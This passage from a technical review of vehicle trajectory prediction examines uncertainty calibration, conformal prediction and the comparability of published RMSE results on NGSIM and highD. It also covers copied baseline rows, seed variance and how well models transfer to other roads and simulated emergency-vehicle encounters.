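Mercat and colleagues therefore checked the uncertainty separately. At 1, 3 and 5 seconds, they compared the average spread their filter predicted with the actual spread of its errors over the whole test set, and found a good match. As they acknowledge, this does not prove that the individual estimates are right. A model that predicted a spread of 3 m for every car would pass this check if half the cars had a true spread of 1 m and the other half 4.1 m, even though it would greatly overestimate the spread for the first group and underestimate it for the second.

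The models in the October 2026 study predict a bell curve for the target's acceleration and another for how fast it turns, draw samples from both, and calculate the path that each sample would produce. To account for uncertainty about the model itself, one version combines five separately trained networks (an ensemble), and the other runs one network 20 times with random parts switched off (dropout).

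The researchers checked 19 confidence levels, from 5% to 95%, and counted how often the recorded position fell inside the region predicted for each level. The stated and actual percentages differed by an average of 12 points for the ensemble and 17 for the dropout version. An earlier model, cVMDx, was slightly better calibrated, with a gap of 10 points, but its RMSE at 5 seconds was 4.43 m, compared with 1.87 m for the ensemble. Good calibration does not make a predictor accurate. If 5% of cars change lane, for example, a model that gives every car a 5% chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a planner work out which cars to watch.

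The study therefore also tested whether the models' uncertainty estimates were higher for windows where their errors were larger. The correlation between estimated uncertainty and average error was 0.33 for the ensemble and 0.34 for the dropout version, compared with 0.05 for cVMDx. High uncertainty in the two new models can therefore help identify some of the windows with large errors, but far from all.

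The researchers corrected the size of the regions with conformal prediction, which sets error bounds from errors on data not used for training. They set aside 685 highD scenarios and, at each time step, measured how far the recorded position in each scenario was from the prediction, relative to the model's predicted spread. They then used the 652nd smallest of the 685 values as the scaling factor for all the test regions at that time step.

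If a new case comes from the same source as the 685, it is equally likely to take any of the 686 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of falling within the first 652 is 652/686, or just over 95%. This holds even if the model's original uncertainty estimates were poor, although poor estimates lead to larger regions. On the 2,747 test scenarios, the regions contained the recorded position in 95.4% of cases for the ensemble and 95.7% for the dropout version. The ensemble's regions were narrower, averaging 2.11 m wide compared with 2.61 m.

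Before this correction, the models' predicted regions were probably too large, since the study reports that at most confidence levels they contained more cases than they should have. The study also lists their coverage as 62 and 67% under a heading of 95%, which would suggest that the regions were far too small. But those figures probably refer to regions of one standard deviation, which would contain only 39% of cases if the errors followed the stated bell curve.

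The 95% guarantee applies to each time step separately, so the chance that a car stays inside the regions for the whole 5 seconds is generally lower. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases, and cases from another road may not. The correction changes the size of a region but not its shape. If a car might stay in its lane or change lanes, a single ellipse large enough to include both possibilities also includes the space between them.

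Most importantly for rare manoeuvres, the 95% is an average over all cases. In traffic where 5% of windows contain a lane change, regions that cover 99% of the other windows could reach 95% overall while covering only 19% of the lane changes. The October 2026 study tests on a balanced set of manoeuvres, which gives lane changes much more weight than they would have in ordinary traffic, but the study does not report coverage for each manoeuvre. Researchers could report this from the same test results, or calculate a separate scaling factor for each manoeuvre the model predicts.

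## What do the published RMSE tables show, and can they be compared?

Many papers compare their models with the NGSIM results that Deo and Trivedi published in 2018. The results are the RMSEs of four of their models at exactly 1 and 5 seconds, on a held-out quarter of the trajectories.

| Model | Tracks it receives | 1 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | Target only | 0.73 m | 6.68 m |
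| LSTM | Target only | 0.68 m | 6.27 m |
| LSTM, fully connected pooling | Target and neighbours | 0.65 m | 4.55 m |
| LSTM, convolutional pooling (CS-LSTM) | Target and neighbours | 0.61 m | 4.37 m |

A model trained only on the target vehicle's track has a 6% lower RMSE at 5 seconds than a constant-velocity baseline. Adding the neighbouring vehicles' tracks lowers the remaining RMSE by 30%, which cuts the mean squared error by about half.

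### Do neighbours help?

This comparison is good evidence that they do, at least on NGSIM. Deo and Trivedi trained and tested all three LSTMs on the same trajectories, with the same windows and the same error formula, so an unusually easy test set or a mistake in the formula would have affected all three results. The two models that use neighbours' tracks combine the tracks in different ways, yet their errors are within 0.2 m of each other and at least 1.7 m below that of the LSTM that ignores neighbours.

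The models that use neighbouring vehicles also have more adjustable weights, which could explain some of the gain, but a further experiment makes this less likely. Deo and Trivedi removed every training window with a vehicle at an odd-numbered grid position in the target's lane, and every test window with one at an even-numbered position. The model with fully connected pooling, which learns separate weights for each position, then did almost as badly as the LSTM without neighbours. It still had all its extra weights but had never trained on vehicles at the same-lane positions that appear in the test. The error of CS-LSTM, which applies the same weights across the grid, rose less.

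Including neighbouring vehicles seems to help much less on highD. *C2F-TP* lists an error at 5 seconds of 3.43 m for an LSTM without neighbours and 3.31 m for CS-LSTM, which includes them. Zhao and colleagues tested their own model with parts removed. Adding the neighbours' past tracks lowered the error from 5.44 to 3.83 m on NGSIM, but only from 3.43 to 3.42 m on highD. However, all ten errors they give for the version without neighbours are identical to those of the LSTM in *C2F-TP*, so they may have copied those numbers instead of running the test.

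If the difference between the datasets is real, the size of the grid may be one reason. The grids in these papers reach 90 to 100 feet (27 to 30 m) ahead of the target. A vehicle takes more than three seconds to cover that distance at NGSIM's average speed, but only about one second at highD's. If a highD driver at that speed keeps a two-second gap, the vehicle ahead is therefore outside the grid. Researchers could check this explanation by testing the same model with a longer grid.

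### Reported scores from 2018 to 2026

*MAVEN-T* (2026), which trains a large network and then a smaller one to imitate it, has the longest recent table, with 21 models on both datasets. *MIAT* (Raskoti, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tests an attention-based model on NGSIM only. The next table adds both papers' results to those of the papers discussed earlier. Each value is the RMSE of the paper's own model at 5 seconds, not averaged over the horizon.

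| Paper | NGSIM | highD | Training/validation/test | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deo and Trivedi, 2018 | 4.37 m | – | 75/–/25 | |
| Song and colleagues, 2020 | 4.04 m | 2.63 m | 70/10/20 | Receives the automated car's future path |
| *C2F-TP*, 2024 | 3.45 m | 2.60 m | 70/20/10 | Score is for the first of two stages |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 3.23 m | 2.43 m | 70/10/20 | Receives the automated car's future path |
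| Raskoti and colleagues, 2025 | 3.26 m | – | 70/10/20 | Best of six settings |
| Chugh and colleagues, 2025 | 6.67 m | 2.16 m | 70/10/20 | Equal numbers of each manoeuvre |
| *MAVEN-T*, 2026 | 2.94 m | 2.40 m | 70/10/20 on NGSIM, by recording on highD | Larger of two networks |
| *From Cues to Horizons*, 2026 | – | 0.99 m | Not stated | About 17 million windows |

Excluding Chugh and colleagues' balanced test set, the reported error on NGSIM falls by a third in eight years, but much of that improvement had appeared by 2019. GRIP's published error of 3.16 m dates from that year and is lower than Zhao and colleagues' 3.23 m, in whose table GRIP does not appear. *MAVEN-T* lists GRIP's successor, GRIP++, also from 2019, at 2.94 m, the same as its own larger network. It also lists three other models with lower errors, between 2.87 and 2.92 m, although it states in the text that the larger network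 has the lowest RMSE at every horizon.

The ranking also depends on the horizon. Zhao and colleagues claim a 4% improvement on NGSIM, based on the mean of the five per-second errors. Their model's error is 6% lower than that of *C2F-TP* at 5 seconds but 34% higher at 1 second (0.43 m against 0.32 m).

### Models with extra information

Deo and Trivedi also list an error of 4.71 m at 5 seconds for GAIL-GRU, the driving model of Kuefler and colleagues. They took this figure from the original paper because both studies used NGSIM, but they warn that GAIL-GRU was tested differently. It drove a simulated car step by step while every surrounding vehicle followed its recorded path. If the vehicle ahead braked after 2 seconds, the model received that vehicle's new position and could slow down. CS-LSTM has to predict all 5 seconds from the history alone.

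This difference favours GAIL-GRU, so it cannot explain why CS-LSTM has the lower error. The 0.34 m gap is still hard to interpret because the two papers used different test windows, and Kuefler and colleagues trained their model to drive like a person rather than to minimise position error.

PiP, Song and colleagues' model, takes the automated car's own future path as an input. They argue that an automated car has a plan, so its predictor can use it.

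In the test, however, the plan is the path a recorded vehicle later took, which can contain information no plan would have had. Suppose the target cuts in after 2 seconds and the recorded driver brakes a second later. The input includes the braking, so the model can infer the cut-in from it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a recorded path is the result of repeated replanning. For testing, they reduce it to one point per second and fit a smooth curve through the points. This removes detail, but five points are still enough to show that the car slowed down.

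They also tested PiP without the plan, which makes the effect of this input measurable.

| RMSE at 5 s | CS-LSTM | PiP without plan | PiP with plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | 4.37 m | 4.27 m | 4.04 m |
| highD | 2.96 m | 2.81 m | 2.63 m |

On NGSIM, PiP's RMSE is 0.33 m lower than CS-LSTM's, but 0.23 m of that difference comes from giving PiP the ego vehicle's planned trajectory. Without the plan, PiP has the same information as CS-LSTM, and its RMSE is only 2% lower on NGSIM and 5% lower on highD.

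Song and colleagues tested whether PiP's predictions are sensible for plans that nobody carried out. They showed 25 people 20 pairs of clips, each pairing real traffic with PiP's prediction for an invented plan. Participants picked the prediction as the less reasonable clip 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the predicted reactions look plausible, but their accuracy can't be checked because there is no recording to compare them with.

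Later papers differ in which PiP result they use for comparison. *Maneuver-based Trajectory Prediction for Self-driving Cars Using Spatio-temporal Convolutional Networks* uses the result without the plan, because it considers a comparison with the full version unfair. *C2F-TP* does the same, on the grounds that the car's future motion is unavailable in real driving. Raskoti and colleagues use the 4.04 m that PiP achieves with the plan, although their own model receives no plan. Zhao and colleagues also use 4.04 m, but their model does receive a plan, so their comparison with PiP is fair. Their comparison with the models in the same table that receive only histories is not. They did not test their full model without the plan, so it is unclear how much the plan affects its RMSE of 3.23 m.

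### One model, several scores

On highD, papers often report different errors for the same baseline, although the errors should be about the same. The table compares the errors that five papers report for the same models when predicting 5 seconds ahead. STDAN and HLTP are two later predictors.

| Model | Song and colleagues | *C2F-TP* | *MAVEN-T* | *From Cues to Horizons* | Chugh and colleagues |
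|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-LSTM | 2.96 m | 3.31 m | 3.31 m | 3.20 m | 6.52 m |
| PiP without plan | 2.81 m | 3.27 m | – | – | – |
| STDAN | – | 2.58 m | 2.58 m | 1.33 m | – |
| HLTP | – | – | 2.66 m | 1.32 m | – |

The small, balanced data set used by Chugh and colleagues probably explains part of their 6.52 m error. The 16% gap between the two values for PiP without the plan is harder to explain. *C2F-TP* followed the original papers and code for its baselines. It may have used a smaller test set than Song and colleagues did, but its main text gives the test share as 10% and its appendix gives 20%. Neither share explains the higher error.

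STDAN's error is about half as large in *From Cues to Horizons*, which retrained all its baselines, as in the other two papers. CS-LSTM's error is only 3% lower there than in *C2F-TP*. An easier test set should have lowered it considerably too, so that cannot fully explain STDAN's lower error. *From Cues to Horizons* does not describe its split or the baselines' settings, so the cause remains unknown. STDAN's reported highD errors differ even more at 1 second, where four papers give 0.08, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.29 m.

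These gaps are larger than most claimed improvements. The 0.99 m in *From Cues to Horizons* is 59% below the 2.40 m in *MAVEN-T*, but this does not show that the first model is 59% more accurate. The first model improves on the HLTP result in its own table by 25%, and the second by 10%. Even those percentages do not settle which model is better, because HLTP may have been trained better in one study than in the other.

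### How copied rows mislead

Combining rows from different papers can create a difference that no experiment measured. The highD table in Zhao and colleagues' paper lists an RMSE of 3.31 m for CS-LSTM, taken from *C2F-TP*, and 2.63 m for PiP, taken from PiP's own paper. PiP therefore appears to be 0.68 m better, about twice the 0.33 m difference that Song and colleagues found when they tested both models.

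Copying can also hide a difference in scoring. Song and colleagues scored S-GAN, a model that generates random possible paths, on the best of three samples, and said so in their table's caption. Nine of the ten S-GAN values in *C2F-TP* are identical to theirs and the tenth differs by 0.01 m, but the *C2F-TP* table has no such note. A reader would assume that S-GAN's error came from a single path, like the other models' errors.

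*MAVEN-T* states that all its methods use the same splits and data processing. But the 60 RMSE values it reports for six older models all match those in *C2F-TP* to the centimetre, although the two papers split highD differently. Retraining six neural networks on a different split would almost certainly have changed some of these values, so the rows were probably copied.

The paper's separate NGSIM results for lane-keeping and lane changes are inconsistent with its overall results. The overall RMSE depends on how common lane changes are, so each model's errors can be used to calculate the share of test windows that contain one. CS-LSTM's errors at 5 seconds are 3.62 m for lane-keeping, 5.28 to 5.45 m for lane changes and 4.53 m overall, which requires a share of 45 to 50%. The larger *MAVEN-T* network's errors are 2.07 m, 3.21 to 3.28 m and 2.94 m, which requires 67 to 72%. One test set cannot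 have both shares, so the tables of separate and overall errors cannot describe the same test. The text also gives the larger network's average improvement over *C2F-TP* on NGSIM as 5.4%, but the listed averages of 1.75 and 1.47 m give 16%.

Combining results from several papers is difficult even when researchers are open about how they did it. *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction For Autonomous Driving Applications* (2019), a review, compiled an early NGSIM table from papers that all reported RMSE at 1 to 5 seconds. For one paper, it used results that another paper had converted to metres; for a second, it combined separate errors along and across the road; and for a third, it averaged the errors from the two sites. Averaging gives only an approximate RMSE. If two sites with equal numbers of samples had RMSEs of 3 and 5 m, the average would be 4 m, but the RMSE over both sites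 would be 4.12 m.

### Constant velocity as a common reference

A constant-velocity prediction has little or nothing to train, so its error mostly reflects the test itself. On NGSIM at 5 seconds, this error was about 6.7 m in tests by Deo and Trivedi and by Mercat and colleagues, but *AI2-Active Safety* reports 4.90 m for a constant-speed prediction. That paper's own model has an error of 2.75 m, the lowest NGSIM value in this section, but the lower baseline suggests that the paper used an easier test or a different formula.

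One way to adjust for this is to divide each model's error by the constant-velocity error from the same paper. The ratio is 0.56 for the model in *AI2-Active Safety* and 0.59 (3.98 m divided by 6.70 m) for the 2019 attention model of Mercat, Gilles and colleagues. The 31% difference in RMSE shrinks to about 6%. Even 6% may overstate the advantage of the model in *AI2-Active Safety*, because the paper defines its errors using whichever predicted path is closest to the recording. The adjustment is also rough, since changing the test set does not change every model's error by the same proportion.

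The same baseline can show when a test is too easy to be informative. At 1 second on highD, *AI2-Active Safety* lists an RMSE of 0.17 m for constant speed, which equals PiP's and is lower than those of the six other published models in the table. The error may be this low partly because the paper's formula averages over the whole second, but a neural network still has little to improve on at this horizon.

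### When does a gain of a few per cent mean something?

A gain of a few per cent on highD means very little if the older model's error was copied from another paper. CS-LSTM's highD error is 12% higher in *C2F-TP* than in the paper by Song and colleagues, so differences between the studies could account for all of a smaller gain. On NGSIM, CS-LSTM's published errors of 4.37 and 4.53 m differ by 4%.

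Training both models on the same data removes this problem, but chance still affects the results. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the windows in random order, so the same code produces a slightly different error for each random seed. If these errors have a standard deviation of 2%, the difference between single runs of two equally good models has a standard deviation of 2.8%, and a 3% gain would be unremarkable. With five runs of each model, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to 1.3%, and the same 3% gain would be fairly good evidence that one model is better.

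*MAVEN-T* used five seeds and says it calculated confidence intervals, but its RMSE tables do not include them. It still draws a conclusion about one of its settings from average errors of 1.50, 1.51 and 1.52 m. Without knowing how much the runs varied, readers cannot tell whether a difference of 1 or 2 cm is real.

More seeds do not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of test vehicles. In the earlier example, 1.5 million overlapping NGSIM windows carried as much information as 8,300 independent ones. If errors vary as much as that example assumed, the standard error is about 1.1% for one model's RMSE and 1.5% for the difference between two models tested on different vehicles. Testing both models on the same vehicles usually reduces the standard error of the difference, because the same cases are difficult for both.

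Researchers can also show an improvement by trying many versions of a model and reporting the best. Raskoti and colleagues varied how strongly training penalised their model for misidentifying the manoeuvre, and got these results on NGSIM.

| Weight of the manoeuvre penalty | 1 | 10 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE at 5 s | 3.61 m | 3.69 m | 3.42 m | 3.51 m | 3.40 m | 3.26 m |

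Their model improves on STDAN's published 3.67 m by only 1.6% with a weight of 1, the setting STDAN uses, and by 11% with a weight of 200. Increasing the weight may really help, since the three best results come from weights of 50 or more, but the error doesn't fall steadily as the weight increases. The results for weights of 1 and 200 also appear in the main comparison with other models. If the researchers chose the weight from these results, they tuned their model on the test set. They also compared six versions of their model with a single version of STDAN.

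Choosing the version with the lowest test error makes a model look more accurate than it is. If six versions are equally good and their measured errors vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2%, the lowest error will on average be 2.5% below their mean. With 20 versions, the average gap is 3.7%. Choosing the version on validation data and testing it once avoids this bias, but some of it can return when dozens of research groups use the same recordings and publish mainly the models that beat earlier results.

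A small gain is more convincing if it appears at most horizons, on both datasets and with several seeds. On highD, *C2F-TP* has a lower average error than STDAN (1.14 m against 1.16 m) but a slightly higher error at 5 seconds (2.60 m against 2.58 m), so these results do not clearly favour either model. The 30% improvement from adding neighbours on NGSIM is far larger than any of the random effects estimated here.

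### What a paper has to report

For its RMSE to be comparable with another paper's, a paper needs to state the following:

- The recordings it used, whether it corrected them, and exactly which vehicles or time periods are in the test set. Percentages are not enough, because two different random splits can both be 70/10/20. A published list of vehicle numbers would settle it.
- The history, horizon, positions per second and spacing between windows, and any rule for selecting cases. Wang and colleagues use 5 seconds of history to predict 3 seconds on highD, so their errors do not belong in a table of 5-second results. Asamoah and colleagues list 0.78 m at 2 seconds on highD for GRIP++, against 0.48 m in *MAVEN-T*, and nearly two-thirds of their test cases are lane changes.
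- Every input the model receives during the test, including any recorded future.
- Which predicted path it scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* does this well. It specifies the mean predicted path and warns that this differs from the path the car would follow with the mean predicted acceleration and turning rate.
- The exact formula, with units and the order of averaging. The formula in Raskoti and colleagues adds up the squared errors over all time steps without dividing by their number, which would make their 5-second results far larger than those of the models they compare with.
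- The source of each baseline's error. If the researchers copied it, they should name the paper and any differences in the test. If they retrained the model, they should give its settings and explain any large gap from the original result. A constant-velocity result on the same windows should always be included.
- The number of seeds, the variation between them, and an error range calculated by resampling vehicles or recordings. The paper should also say how many versions the researchers tried and which data they used to choose between them.

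If researchers published the predicted and recorded positions for every test window, labelled by vehicle and time, others could check many of these details. They could apply their own RMSE formula, separate out the lane changes, or compare two models using only the test windows they share.

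## Do low errors carry over to other roads and unusual situations?

The usual NGSIM and highD tests draw training and test cases from the same few stretches of road. An automated car must also handle other roads, as well as events that are rare or absent in those recordings. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" when the traffic a model is used in differs from the traffic it was trained on.

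Speed is the simplest example, since vehicles average 28 m/s in highD and 8 m/s in NGSIM. Before a neural network receives a speed, software usually subtracts the training average and divides by the training standard deviation. If a network is trained only on highD and that standard deviation is 7 m/s, an average highD vehicle has an input of 0 and an average NGSIM vehicle has an input of −2.9. The network was trained on few values that low, so its output for them depends on how its fitted curves happen to continue outside the range of most of its training data.

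A model can also learn the lane layout and driving habits of its training sites. German drivers have to keep right and normally overtake on the left, while Californian drivers commonly pass on either side. A predictor trained on highD could therefore underestimate the probability that a Californian driver will pass on the right.

The datasets differ even more in stop-and-go driving. Wang and colleagues counted the windows in which the first of five vehicles varied its speed by at least 0.05 m/s around a moving average. In highD, only 62 of 1,847 test windows (3%) qualified, although they had selected the stretches with more variable speeds. In NGSIM, 3,665 of 4,000 windows on US-101 (92%) and 3,485 of 4,000 on I-80 (87%) did. Noise in NGSIM's recorded speeds may explain part of that gap.

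### From German highways to Californian ones

Wang and colleagues trained their model, SSP-DMGTimeNet, and several others on highD, then ran them unchanged on those 8,000 NGSIM windows, without recalculating the averages used to rescale the inputs. They measured the mean absolute error in speed over a 3-second horizon, not the RMSE in position. A speed error of 1.3 m/s that kept the same sign would put the predicted position almost 4 m off after 3 seconds.

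Their simple baselines included the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind another vehicle:

$$a = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $a_{\max}$ is the maximum acceleration, $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $v_0$ is the speed its driver would prefer on an empty road, and $s$ is the gap to the vehicle ahead. The gap the driver wants, $s^*$, grows with speed and with how quickly the actual gap is closing. In this test, the first vehicle kept a constant speed, and the formula determined the motion of the four behind it.

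| Model | highD | US-101 | I-80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with input from the vehicle ahead | 0.10 m/s | 3.34 m/s | 3.72 m/s |
| Transformer (attention model) | 0.16 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 1.28 m/s |
| LSTM | 0.21 m/s | 2.33 m/s | 2.15 m/s |
| SSP-DMGTimeNet | 0.35 m/s | 1.32 m/s | 1.25 m/s |
| IDM | 0.37 m/s | 0.81 m/s | 0.78 m/s |

The model with the lowest error on highD has the highest error on both NGSIM roads in California, where its error is more than 30 times as large as on highD. IDM, a car-following formula, ranks seventh of the ten models on highD but first on both NGSIM roads. Two other car-following formulas have the highest errors on highD, yet they also beat every model with learned components on NGSIM.

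Some of the increase is unrelated to transfer. IDM's error also roughly doubles, so the NGSIM windows are harder to predict. Chugh and colleagues also found higher errors on NGSIM for every model they evaluated, and they point to inaccurate annotations in the dataset. But harder data alone probably would not reverse the ranking.

Differences in recording quality might affect how well a model carries over from one dataset to the other. Two of the eight inputs to SSP-DMGTimeNet are accelerations, which are far noisier in NGSIM than in highD, while IDM needs only speeds and gaps. If the other learned models received the same inputs, they may have reacted to noise as if it were real movement. Retraining them without accelerations would be a simple way to check.

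Wang and colleagues emphasise a different result, string stability. A line of vehicles is string-stable if a disturbance, such as one driver braking briefly, shrinks as it passes back along the line. SSP-DMGTimeNet predicted growing disturbances in only about 4% of the NGSIM windows, and they present this as evidence that its behaviour transfers. In the recorded traffic, however, disturbances grew in about 98% of the windows where they could be measured. Noise probably inflates that figure. Even so, a model trained to damp disturbances will damp them on any road, whether or not the drivers there do.

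### Two ways to measure transfer

*MAVEN-T* reports a transfer test in both directions for the smaller of its two networks. The values are RMSEs averaged over the five seconds.

| Trained on | Tested on NGSIM | Tested on highD |
|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | 1.50 m | 1.31 m |
| highD | 1.83 m | 1.06 m |

Each row compares one network on two test sets. The highD-trained network's error rises by 73% when it moves to NGSIM, while the NGSIM-trained network's error falls by 13% when it moves to highD. Each column compares the two networks on the same test set, and the one trained on the other dataset always has the higher error, by 22% on NGSIM and 24% on highD. The columns show the effect of training on a different dataset, because both networks face the same traffic and the same recording errors. The rows alone would wrongly suggest that the NGSIM-trained network transfers perfectly. Wang and colleagues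 trained nothing on NGSIM, so their results allow only the row comparison.

A loss of 22 to 24% would be modest. The highD-trained network's error of 1.83 m on NGSIM is slightly below the 1.87 m that *MAVEN-T* lists for STDAN, a model trained on NGSIM. Because the paper's other tables contain inconsistencies, other researchers should repeat this result before anyone relies on it. The transfer test also has no constant-velocity baseline, so it doesn't show whether the transferred networks would still beat one.

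Good results on a second dataset don't necessarily show that a trained model transfers. Asamoah and colleagues present their highD results as evidence that their model generalises beyond NGSIM, but they appear to have trained it on highD as well. If so, the results support the model's design but don't show that a trained model would work on a new road.

### What helps or harms transfer?

The most detailed study of this question, *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025), uses Argoverse 2 and Waymo Open Motion instead of NGSIM and highD. Both are large datasets recorded by sensor-equipped cars, mainly in American cities. The researchers trained models on each dataset and tested them on the other. They gave both datasets the same format, with 5 seconds of history, a 4.1-second prediction horizon, one target per scene, and only the map details that both contain.

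They compared two published networks, QCNet (7.6 million parameters) and Forecast-MAE (1.9 million), with their own smaller one (0.35 million). Their network represents every path as a polynomial, a smooth curve defined by a few coefficients, so it cannot reproduce jitter in the recorded positions. They also varied whether a model was trained only on the designated target or on the surrounding vehicles too.

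Both choices helped the small network. When it was trained equally on all vehicles in Waymo, its average error for the best of six paths rose by 70% on Argoverse 2, compared with 84% when it was trained on the target vehicle alone. QCNet's final error for the best of six paths was 0.70 m on Waymo, against 0.80 m for the small network. On Argoverse 2, QCNet's error rose to 1.21 m and the small network's to 1.20 m, so QCNet's lead disappeared. The comparison is not quite even, because memory limits forced the researchers to restrict QCNet to the nearest 50 vehicles and 80 map elements.

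Yao and colleagues expected models trained on Waymo to transfer better because Waymo supplied more than twice as many training cases, but they concluded that these models transferred worse. Their average displacement errors for the small network, trained on all vehicles and predicting a single path, can be arranged like the figures from *MAVEN-T*.

| Trained on | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
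|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 1.16 m | 1.14 m |
| Waymo | 1.46 m | 0.82 m |

Across the rows, the Waymo-trained version scores 78% worse on Argoverse 2 than on Waymo, while the Argoverse-trained version scores no worse on Waymo than on Argoverse 2. This comparison is the basis for the paper's conclusion. Down the columns, training on the other dataset makes the score 26% worse on Argoverse 2 and 39% worse on Waymo. By that measure, the larger dataset, Waymo, transferred better, at least for this model and this score.

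Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on Argoverse 2. First, Waymo's original format has only 1.1 seconds of history, and extending it to 5 seconds may have moved many difficult manoeuvres from the prediction horizon into the history, which would make the training task easier. Consistent with this, they found that vehicles kept closer to a constant-velocity path after 5 seconds of history than after 1.1. Second, Argoverse 2 is noisier, and models trained on clean tracks may perform poorly on noisy ones. They tested neither explanation in a controlled experiment. If either is right, a model trained on highD's clean, mostly steady traffic could be expected to have difficulty with NGSIM's noisy queues.

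### Emergency vehicles in a simulated city

*SIREN-Bench* tests predictors in situations that ordinary recordings rarely contain, where an ambulance or fire engine runs a red light or squeezes between queues and the surrounding drivers brake or move aside. Its developers linked the simulators SUMO, which controls the overall traffic, and CARLA, which moves the individual vehicles. They staged seven encounters, each with 20 or 30 background vehicles, and ran nine predictors on them.

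Three of the predictors were trained on NGSIM: CS-LSTM by Deo and Trivedi, STDAN, and a later model called BAT. Four were trained on Argoverse 2. The other two, constant velocity and IDM, need no training. The table gives the average displacement error over 5 seconds, in metres.

| Encounter | Samples | Constant velocity | CS-LSTM | STDAN | BAT | Four Argoverse 2 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
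| Passing between two queues | 914 | 1.63 | 2.63 | 3.99 | 9.14 | 1.62–1.79 |
| Others change lane to clear the way | 1,371 | 1.17 | 3.57 | 6.02 | 9.55 | 1.32–1.58 |
| Red light, traffic in same direction | 825 | 0.96 | 2.92 | 4.20 | 8.17 | 2.26–2.71 |
| Red light, crossing traffic | 1,247 | 0.68 | 2.54 | 3.11 | 6.06 | 1.26–1.88 |
| Stop sign, traffic in same direction | 605 | 1.95 | 3.25 | 4.58 | 4.80 | 2.13–3.47 |
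| Stop sign, crossing traffic | 340 | 2.86 | 4.63 | 7.87 | 8.40 | 2.50–3.57 |
| Right turn using the shoulder | 1,760 | 0.85 | 1.82 | 2.38 | 3.42 | 1.05–2.05 |
| Mean of the seven | | 1.44 | 3.05 | 4.59 | 7.08 | 1.88–2.38 |

Constant velocity has the lowest mean error, and the three NGSIM-trained models have larger errors than it in every encounter. IDM's mean error is 1.86 m. An Argoverse 2 model beats constant velocity in two encounters, in one of them by only 1 cm. When the NGSIM-trained and Argoverse 2 models each produce six paths and only the closest is scored, their mean errors fall to between 0.61 and 0.74 m, but constant velocity still produces only one path.

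On NGSIM, CS-LSTM's published RMSE at 5 seconds is 35% below that of constant velocity, and STDAN's is 45% below. In the simulated encounters, both models do worse than constant velocity, and their ranking reverses. Constant velocity's RMSE at 5 seconds is 5.56 m, CS-LSTM's is 8.47 m (52% higher) and STDAN's is 13.10 m (136% higher). Constant velocity has a lower RMSE in the encounters than on NGSIM, where it was 6.68 m, so the encounters are not harder by that measure.

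These results are good evidence that the NGSIM-trained models, used as they are, fail in this setting, but how badly they fail is less certain. Each encounter is a single simulated episode of 25 to 45 seconds, and the samples start a tenth of a second apart, so the 7,062 samples contain far fewer distinct events. The encounter with the highest errors for most models also has the fewest samples. The other drivers are software and may not move aside as people would.

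The results do not show the cause, because several things changed at once. The models moved from highways to city junctions, from recorded drivers to simulated ones, and from ordinary traffic to traffic reacting to an emergency vehicle. The developers also had to adapt the new data to each model's input format. The Argoverse 2 models did better, which fits the idea that training on city traffic helps, but they also receive maps and 5 seconds of history instead of 3.

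CS-LSTM seems to have trouble with ordinary city movement as well as with unusual reactions to an emergency. At the red light with crossing traffic, the constant-velocity model is off by only 0.68 m on average, so most vehicles there must be standing still or moving steadily. CS-LSTM's error there is almost four times as large.

*SIREN-Bench*'s simulator can replay the same streets and traffic with an emergency vehicle that has no special privileges. Such replays could help separate the causes of the high errors, but the first release doesn't include any. If the errors stayed high in them, the emergency could not be the main cause. Retraining the models on ordinary simulated traffic and then testing them on the emergency episodes would isolate the effect of the unusual behaviour.

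### What would be a fair test for a highway model?

A predictor meant for highways need not work at a stop sign, and a manufacturer can restrict an automated car to the roads it was built for. This is a reasonable reply to *SIREN-Bench* but a weaker one to Wang and colleagues, who tested only on highways. A predictor for German highways has to work at 30 km/h as well as at 100 km/h, because traffic queues form there too.

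For a fair test, researchers would first state where the model is supposed to work, for example on highways with two to four lanes per direction, in daylight and dry weather, including congestion. They would then train it on several such highways and test it on others. Splitting highD by location is a start, but a stronger test would add recordings that another team made in another country with other equipment, after measuring the noise in those recordings.

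The test should also include unusual highway events, such as a breakdown on the hard shoulder, a lane closed for roadworks or an emergency vehicle passing through. German drivers must open a corridor for emergency vehicles as soon as traffic slows to a crawl. The first two *SIREN-Bench* encounters could be rebuilt on a simulated highway.

Two comparisons would make the results interpretable. Comparing the transferred model with a copy trained on the new road would show how much error training elsewhere adds. Comparing it with constant velocity and IDM would show whether it is still worth using, since a model with 20% higher error than the local copy could be well ahead of both baselines or behind them.

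### Rare manoeuvres on a familiar road

Rare situations can also occur on the road a predictor was trained on. *MAVEN-T* gives separate NGSIM errors at 5 seconds for lane-keeping and for lane changes in each direction. All seven models it lists have errors 42 to 59% higher in lane changes than in lane-keeping. The paper claims that its gains are largest for lane changes, but its larger network improves on HLTP by about 15% in both lane-keeping and left changes, and by about 13% in right changes.

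Lane changes barely affect an overall RMSE. The next table combines the paper's separate errors for lane-keeping and lane changes, assuming that 5% of windows contain a lane change, half in each direction. The last row shows a hypothetical model that matches the larger *MAVEN-T* network in lane-keeping but is no better than CS-LSTM in lane changes.

| Model | Lane-keeping | Lane changes | Overall |
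|---|---|---|---|
| CS-LSTM | 3.62 m | 5.37 m | 3.73 m |
| *MAVEN-T*, larger network | 2.07 m | 3.25 m | 2.14 m |
| Invented model | 2.07 m | 5.37 m | 2.35 m |

The *MAVEN-T* network improves the overall error by 42%. The invented model improves it by 37% without predicting lane changes any better than a network from 2018. (These separate errors do not fit the paper's own overall results, so they serve here only as an illustration.)

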